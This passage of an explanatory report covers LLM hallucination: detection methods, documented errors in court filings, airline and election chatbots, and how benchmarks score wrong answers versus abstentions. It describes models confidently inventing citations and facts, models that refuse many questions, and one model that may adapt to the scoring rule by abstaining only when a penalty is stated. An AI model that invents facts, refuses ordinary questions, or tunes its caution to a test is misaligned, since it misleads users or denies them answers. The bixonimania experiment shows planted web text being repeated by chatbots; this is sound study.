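A system that abstains when entropy exceeds a threshold such as 0.9 would answer in the second case and decline in the third. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. If eight of the ten answers named Haruki Murakami, the entropy would still be 0.64, and the system would give the wrong name.

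Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 79.0%. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached 69.1%, and a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true reached 69.8%. The models, all now old, were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Grouping can go wrong when answers differ only in how much detail they give. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely hallucination.

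Repeated answers are harder to compare when they are long, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and compared several new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

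Consistent errors are the main limitation. Sebastian Farquhar, the paper's first author, says in a University of Oxford news release (2024) that the method won't catch them and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. If many web pages share the same mistake, a model trained on them may repeat it every time. The internal detectors may do better on some consistent errors, because Cavus and colleagues trained theirs on questions that the model always got wrong. But if a model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a true fact, its internal activity may show no uncertainty either.

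Sampling ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as producing one. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes semantic entropy probes, a follow-up from Oxford that takes less computation because it estimates the entropy from the model's internal activity instead of from repeated answers.

### Hallucination detection as detection of unfamiliar input

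Long reasoning is harder to compare across samples, because two correct solutions may use different steps. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) instead detect hallucinations from a single answer, using methods from image recognition. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other, and researchers have developed many ways to detect such unfamiliar input. Choosing the next token is also a kind of classification, with one category for each token in the vocabulary.

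In the last step of its calculation, the model has a list of numbers *z*, which one can picture as a point in space. Each token *v* has its own weights *w*ᵥ and offset *b*ᵥ, and its score is *w*ᵥ · *z* + *b*ᵥ. The space therefore divides into regions, one for each token that could score highest. If the point is near a border, a small change would make a different token the favourite, which is a sign of uncertainty. Let *f* be the current favourite and *c* an alternative. The approximate distance from the point to the region of *c* is

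D = |(*w*_f − *w*_c) · *z* + (*b*_f − *b*_c)| / ‖*w*_f − *w*_c‖

The numerator is the difference between the two tokens' scores. For example, if the scores were 12 and 10 and the denominator were 4, the distance would be 0.5. If the alternative scored 11.8 instead of 10, the distance would be 0.05.

The detector averages this distance over the leading alternatives, usually 100 or 1,000, then over all the tokens in the answer. It also adjusts for how far the point lies from the centre of the activity seen in training. Liu and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they used the model's weights to estimate that centre as the place where all the tokens' scores are as equal as possible. The detector needs no training of its own and slowed the model by only about 2%.

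The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B. Perplexity here refers to the model's uncertainty about its own answer.

| Method | Everyday reasoning (CSQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2% / 61.9% | 69.6% / 71.5% | 72.9% / 71.7% |
| Semantic entropy, three answers | 60.6% / 59.1% | 64.4% / 66.8% | 64.7% / 69.6% |
| Distance to borders | 69.2% / 72.5% | 76.4% / 77.2% | 76.2% / 78.2% |

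The distance method did best in all six comparisons. It beat perplexity, which takes just as little compute, by 3 to 11 points. The comparison with semantic entropy is less fair because semantic entropy was computed from three answers instead of the usual ten. Liu and colleagues also report that their method's advantage can shrink on datasets with short factual answers, such as TriviaQA, which semantic entropy was designed to handle.

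They count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic errors, and they never measure whether a question resembles the training data. Their results show that a tool for detecting unfamiliar input can also detect wrong answers. The results don't show that unfamiliarity caused those answers, because a model can be near a border even on an ordinary question.

### When the detector meets unfamiliar questions

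A detector trained on examples can fail on new kinds of question, just as a language model can. In the *Nature* study, a detector trained on the internal activity of Llama, Falcon and Mistral models became less accurate when the test questions came from a different dataset. Cavus and colleagues' biomedical detector fell from 96.9% to 62.6% on trivia, although their trivia detector still reached 86.8% on biomedical questions. In Gao and colleagues' study, the detector for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time on questions about invented things, where a warning would be especially useful, and did worse than randomly chosen neurons.

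A detector built for one model may not work on another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against assuming that features keep the same meaning across models. The studies of internal activity cited here cover downloadable models with at most 70 billion parameters, except for Anthropic's study of its own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't repeat these studies on the strongest commercial systems without access to their internal activity, but they can still sample ten answers and compare them.

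## Errors recorded in systems people use

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in a court filing or on an airline's website can't see the model's internal activity or other answers the model might give to the same question. Anyone investigating an error afterwards usually has only the answer to work from. The error may come from the training data, a retrieved document, the prompt or a guess by the model, and any of these can produce the same sentence.

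### Invented court cases

Invented legal citations are unusually well documented because judges and opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case in a filing. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects the resulting court decisions. According to Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor, his database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gave the total as 129 in about May 2025.

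The count has grown roughly seventeenfold, but this is weak evidence of whether models have become more or less accurate. It would also grow if more people used AI to write filings, if more judges checked the citations, or if Charlotin heard about more decisions. Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings whose citations are all correct. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out fake citations that never led to such a decision, so the true number must be higher. Charlotin also makes some exceptions for cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

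In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cited the database and observed that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The reply brief contained 21 errors, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that the court concluded the lawyer had used AI to write much or all of the brief without checking it. Legal Newsline adds that the lawyer first denied using AI, then admitted using it to improve the prose but blamed "publicly available sources" for the fake citations.

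If the lawyer's second account were true, the fault would lie in text that somebody else had published. Given the court's conclusion, it is more likely that a model guessed the citations. A model learns the form of a citation from thousands of examples, and a request for a case that supports an argument implies that such a case exists, much as "What does it mean?" implies that an invented term has a meaning. But a court can punish a lawyer for not checking citations without finding out how a model produced them, and a brief doesn't include the conversation with the model.

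Legal research tools that retrieve real case law before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The library is also concerned with how legal databases represent invented cases. A fake case with its own entry could appear in search results and lead to further errors.

### The Air Canada chatbot

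The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case often cited as an example of chatbot hallucination, may not have used a language model. According to the small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

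OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after that conversation. At the time, many customer-service chatbots gave answers that employees had written in advance. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. When Moffatt complained, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. An update would make sense if an employee had written the answer, or if the chatbot was using an old copy of the policy. A language model could also have produced the wrong answer from the correct page. The decision doesn't include enough evidence to tell which of these happened.

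The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, which in the tribunal's view amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

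### Bixonimania

An error is easier to trace if someone planted it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted a few mentions of it online. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* dates the first posts to 2024. She told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she used blogs and preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). The lead author and the author's university did not exist. One preprint stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory.

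Osmanovic Thunström then described the symptoms to chatbots, which first suggested real problems such as conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they eventually suggested bixonimania.

A model could invent a court case from ordinary surnames and a plausible year, but it is very unlikely to guess the word "bixonimania", so the planted text must have reached these systems. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training data, especially Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but also mentions that chatbots now use live information from the web. She noticed "immediately" that the systems had picked up the posts, which suggests they used web search, since a search engine can find a new page within days while a new model takes months to train. Testing the same models with web search turned off would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

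The prompts also played a part, because the disease came up only after she had steered the conversation towards it. Her experiment shows that a chatbot can repeat a planted disease, but it doesn't measure how often a patient with sore eyes would hear about one. People also spread the invention. A peer-reviewed paper cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave chatbots a more respectable source for it.

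### Bad pages in search results

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, became notorious in May 2024 for recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza. The advice closely matched an old joke on Reddit, so its origin was easier to identify than that of most errors.

For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the summaries that Google Lens gives when someone searches with an image. Its staff searched with screenshots from misleading videos they had already investigated, including some that supposedly showed the Air India crash of June 2025. For at least ten of the clips, the summaries didn't identify the videos as misleading. Full Fact had already published accurate information about the clips online, so Google's system either didn't retrieve those articles or didn't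 use them properly.

In a later investigation, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. The results can't show how often chatbots are wrong in general, because Full Fact deliberately chose subjects about which false material was already spreading.

Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, traced some of the chatbots' errors to particular web pages. For the Washington Post, they had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides to the midterm elections, using addresses in every US county. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district and cited a website that contained the same mistake. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, who described himself as "just a guy with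 a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used the page and has since corrected it.

This is an example of "garbage in, garbage out" through retrieval, and one model may also have repeated another's mistake. No retraining is needed, unlike in the model collapse experiments, so an error can spread as soon as a search engine finds the page.

Other errors in the voter guides are harder to explain. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. The model may have misread a page that listed several contests, or the page may have been wrong. Companies can investigate such errors using records that outsiders don't have. Amazon, for example, said it had identified the cause of the errors in its Alexa guides.

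### An audit of voting information

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports an audit of six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, which gave 2,400 answers.

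For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote complete answers from official sources. A language model then checked the chatbots' answers for possible problems, and seven analysts classified each one. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or false. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

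Four questions produced outdated or false answers at least seven times out of 12 (six models in two languages).

| State and question | Common error | Rule for the 2026 election |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania: will I hear about a mistake on my mail ballot? | A wrong or missing date on the envelope can invalidate the ballot | A date error alone can't invalidate it, after a 2025 court ruling |
| Arizona: how do I fix a signature that officials can't verify? | Voters have five business days after the election | Voters have five calendar days |
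| Minnesota: what do I need to apply for an absentee ballot? | The witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any adult US citizen can be the witness |
| Ohio: can I vote if I missed the deadline for changing my address? | Wrong instructions about which polling place to use | The answer depends on the voter's circumstances |

In the first three rows, the models mostly repeated rules that used to be correct, so the web pages and training data behind these answers could have been accurate when people wrote them. A rule that applied for years will appear on many pages, while its replacement may appear on only a few.

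Comparing errors across models gives some clues about their causes. Five of the six models gave the old Arizona deadline, and de la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information was hard to find. In North Carolina, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 27% to 87% depending on the model. At least some systems must have had access to the necessary information, so the weaker results probably reflect differences in how well the models found or used it. This reasoning has limits, since models can share outdated training data as well as outdated search results.

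When asked about a Utah voting rule, the models could usually supply the information a voter needed, but mainly if the voter already knew what to ask. Utah voters are supposed to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

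Answers without citations were much worse than average. Only about a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The model had probably produced these answers from its parameters, without a web search. This suggests that retrieval helps, but the comparison isn't controlled, because systems may skip the search more often for some kinds of question.

Using more official sources didn't guarantee a better answer. Government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but Gemini still came second, with 84% of its answers accurate and complete.

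Switching to Spanish lowered the share of accurate and complete answers from 71% to 55%. About two-thirds of that drop came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. The States United Democracy Center, another US nonprofit, also found that chatbots gave technically accurate answers with important gaps, such as not directing voters to official sources.

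The models handled the leading questions much better. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and agreed with it in only 11 of 600. A language model scored the answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample. De la Fuente and colleagues describe this as a best case, because they used well-known controversies and didn't dispute the models' answers. In the UNESCO-backed climate study, a single objection often made a model abandon a correct answer.

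These rates shouldn't be applied to all election questions. The researchers chose states partly for their recent legal changes and disputes, where outdated answers are most likely. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the companies add to their public products. The test took place in June, so it doesn't show how accurate ChatGPT was when people voted in November. By 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT was receiving voting information directly from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials.

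Testing a product can lead its maker to change it. After Schaul and Duncan contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled requests for such guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their work with Democracy Works, and Google said its system automatically checks claims against trusted data. Changes like Amazon's and OpenAI's may help users, but they make the test hard for others to repeat.

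### How scoring changes the result

The same answers can produce very different failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure. In the English part of the voting audit, 29% of answers fell short, 12% could seriously mislead a voter, and 6% were false for reasons other than being out of date. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's study of four chatbots, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36% contained a factual error.

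Abstentions also complicate the comparison. In the Washington Post's test, 48% of the voter guides didn't name a congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. This means about 11% of all guides named the wrong district and about 41% named the right one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts, mainly because they usually didn't name one.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that the share of chatbot responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, The Decoder reports. Part of the increase came from chatbots answering more often, as refusals fell from 31% to zero. Excluding refusals, the share rose from about 26% to 35%. If every response that was neither false nor a refusal corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%.

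Chatbots had also gained web access. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access and the decline in refusals each made some answers better and others worse. Because the companies made both changes within the same year, the yearly totals don't separate their effects.

### Why people miss the errors

The wording of an answer often doesn't show that it may be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models frequently gave definite answers about rules that had recently changed or that depended on a voter's circumstances. Omissions are even harder to notice. The Spanish answers in their audit were at least as long as the English ones, so readers couldn't tell from the length whether something was missing.

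General disclaimers may not help much. Most of the Washington Post's voter guides included a warning or a suggestion to check an official site, but it often came after hundreds of words of detail that seemed reliable. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that people should check official sources but generally don't. Citations can also create false confidence, because a link to a small website looks much like a link to a county election office.

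Professional training isn't a reliable defence either. The lawyer in the *Fletcher* case didn't check the citations, and the researchers who cited the bixonimania preprint evidently hadn't read it closely. But cases like these can't show how often people miss errors, because a lawyer who notices a fake citation deletes it and no court hears about it.

A chatbot can make many mistakes and still leave people no worse informed than the sources they would otherwise have used, so measuring what users believe is more informative than counting its mistakes. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK's AI Security Institute asked people whether they used AI to learn about politics around the 2024 general election, and tested how it affected their knowledge. The results suggest that fears about chatbots misinforming voters may be somewhat exaggerated. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would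 handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard that compared chatbots with traditional search results. The chatbots did better than the search results, while the AI summaries above those results did worse.

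## Benchmarks that count wrong answers and abstentions

A benchmark, unlike a list of court cases, gives the number of failures out of a known number of attempts. But publishers calculate their rates from different totals, and a model that looks better on one measure can look much worse on another.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two small OpenAI models. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

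| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions (accuracy) | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Not answered | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 96.7% | 24.8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 78.9% | 56.5% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first. Over 1,000 such questions, o4-mini would give about 46 more right answers than GPT-5-mini and 560 more wrong ones.

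Dividing a model's wrong answers by the total of its wrong answers and abstentions measures how readily it guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. This share doesn't measure how many falsehoods a user will see, and it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. The share is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If the model then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but the share is now 10 out of 20, or 50%.

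### How AA-Omniscience works

That share is the "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognised sources. It tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough, and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

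The models get no documents and no web search. Their instructions ask for just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

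accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

An index of 0 means that a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more often than the other models they tried. The grader's instructions aren't entirely consistent, since they count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28. Changing the grader can also change the results. Scores rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its wider collection of tests in August.

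GPT-5 helped write the questions, which could favour OpenAI's models, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Any advantage can't have been decisive, because GPT-5 itself had an index of about −10. The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources, so we can learn little from the results about the gaps between languages that the climate and voting studies found.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy and those it had already published, added new ones, and corrected faulty or ambiguous ones. Models scored two points lower on average because the selection of questions changed. The current set has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model answers each question once. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train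 on them. Outsiders can run a separate public sample, and the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991).

### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

When the benchmark first appeared, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. But Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions.

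Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index of 13, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports, although its hallucination rate was 88%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the model's accuracy as 54% and treats the 88% as a share of all answers, but the two figures would then add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so about 40% of all answers were wrong. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which is close to the published index.

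Newer models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured by September, but it also answered more questions and had a higher hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5. Its extra right and wrong answers cancelled out in the index.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
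|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | about 63% | about 19% | 51% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | 4.2% | at least 43 |

Some of these figures come from applying the formulas to published ones. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, both the highest on the current test. The difference, 12%, is the share of all questions the model answered wrongly, but those wrong answers make up 57% of the questions it didn't get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value of this second rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

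Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both about 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon has the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The article's summary says Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which repeats the mistake about the denominator. Here the mistake exaggerates how often the model is wrong, because Carbon answers at most 2.3% of all the questions incorrectly.

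The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, is that of LFM3-1.7B, a model with under two billion parameters. In September the lowest was 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Models this small know few of the answers, so they can reach such rates only by rarely giving a wrong one, usually by abstaining. A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful unless it also answers many questions correctly.

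GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was tested on the older set of questions, so its results can't be fairly ranked against those of Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, but they can be compared with those of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Wrong answers fell from roughly 38% to 19% of all questions.

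A model's score also depends on its settings. Claude Fable 5.2 has the three highest scores on the current test, 67, 65 and 64, each at a different level of reasoning effort. The tests of the Fable models also use Anthropic's default fallback, which sends a request to another Claude model if Anthropic's safety system flags it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the fallback produced about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis' main tests, so a score under one model's name can include some answers from another.

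### Answers from memory and answers from documents

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but many people use chatbots that search the web before answering. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models answered 60% to 84% of questions on a Google benchmark correctly with web search, and did significantly worse from memory. A model that often guesses on AA-Omniscience may therefore give far fewer wrong answers when it can search the web.

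Jackson and colleagues argue that memory is still worth testing because a model with more knowledge needs fewer searches and may search better, since it already understands the terms and acronyms in the question. But their test can't detect when a model fails to find the current page or misreads it, as in the voting audit, where models repeated deadlines that had changed. A product's instructions may also encourage abstention less than the benchmark's do.

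A test of faithfulness needs a source to check against. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, AI agents do legal work based on a set of documents. The test has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges grades each piece of work on a list of criteria. The test also compares the work with the source documents. Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion.

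This is close to the opposite of AA-Omniscience, because the model has the documents it needs. It usually has little reason to abstain, and its likely errors are misreading the documents or adding to them. A model could recall thousands of legal facts correctly and still say a contract contains a clause that isn't there. The scoring is also much harsher, because one material invention cancels an otherwise perfect piece of work. That seems reasonable for legal work, where an invented case can lead to sanctions.

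Other document tests don't isolate hallucination in this way. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, consists of questions about 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. A response gets credit only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 criteria per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would score about 33%, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Astra's statements were unsupported. Some of the failures are probably omissions or errors of reasoning.

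### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks helps hallucination persist. In November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The three gave different answers, all wrong. On a test scored by accuracy, guessing is the best strategy, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, while a correct guess scores one.

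Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × *L*

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

*q* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive as a penalty of *L* without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and *L*/(1 + *L*) for an abstention. Matching a penalty of 3, for example, means giving three-quarters of a point for an abstention.

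The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1, which suits some purposes better than others because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Which model is better can also depend on the penalty. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered 45% of the questions correctly, Claude Fable 5.2 would give 34 more right answers per 100 questions and about 10 more wrong ones. Claude would be the better choice unless a wrong answer did at least three and a half times as much harm as a right one did good. If Carbon's accuracy is higher than 45%, that break-even point is lower.

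Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades chat responses from 1 to 10. Even there, the grader's instructions could lead it to give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a helpful response containing hallucinations a 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, also reports calibration, but that can't replace a count of wrong answers, because a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

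The situation has changed somewhat since that survey, as AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Accuracy accounts for 10 percentage points of that weight and a low hallucination rate for the other 5. But the hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. At Claude Fable 5.2's current figures, turning one abstention into a correct answer would very slightly lower the model's overall score, because the higher hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

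### Telling the model how the test is scored

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule with each question, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large, as students do in exams. When GPT-5-mini was told to make its best guess, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% with the same instruction, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

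They also tested whether ordinary scoring discourages a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. This method is similar to semantic entropy but takes less computation, and it too misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

The researchers ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the check, then the figure with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

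| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Wrong answers, plain question | Accuracy, no-penalty rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 61% | 28% / 9% | 71% / 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 42% | 44% / 14% | 50% / 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 36% | 47% / 15% | 49% / 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 34% | 30% / 20% | 46% / 47% |

With plain questions, the check cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy by ten points. A developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. It would be worth using if the harm from a wrong answer were more than about half the benefit of a right one.

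The rise from 71% to 73% is less impressive because it came from a different procedure. When the rule was never to abstain, the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt to pick the better of two answers. The result shows that a second answer can be useful under either rule, but not that the same check lowers accuracy under one rule and raises it under the other.

The results with a penalty of 1 are a fairer test, because the check stayed the same. The penalty was enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models, whether or not the prompt stated it. The check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the prompt stated the penalty, and from 0.43 to 0.52 when the researchers asked plain questions and applied the penalty afterwards.

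Stating the penalty also made the models more careful. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But all four models were still overconfident at the higher stated penalties of 3 and 9. They scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues point out several limits of their study. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so plain questions are closer to ordinary use. Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstained ignores useful intermediate answers, such as a guess labelled as a guess. They didn't tune the models or equalise their costs, so the study isn't a ranking of the four models.

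Penalties can also reward too much caution. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have had an index of 0, placing it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. No real model came close, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to one-third. Refusals also leave users without answers. On Google's benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory.

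The larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how much of today's hallucination exists because developers respond to accuracy scores. The survey and the SimpleQA results show that these scores reward guessing, but nobody has compared models developed under different scoring rules. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell sharply while its accuracy rose, so developers can improve both at once. That doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, because by then a widely followed ranking penalised wrong answers. A model might also learn to abstain only when the prompt states a penalty, and keep guessing in ordinary conversations.

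### A rate that changed overnight

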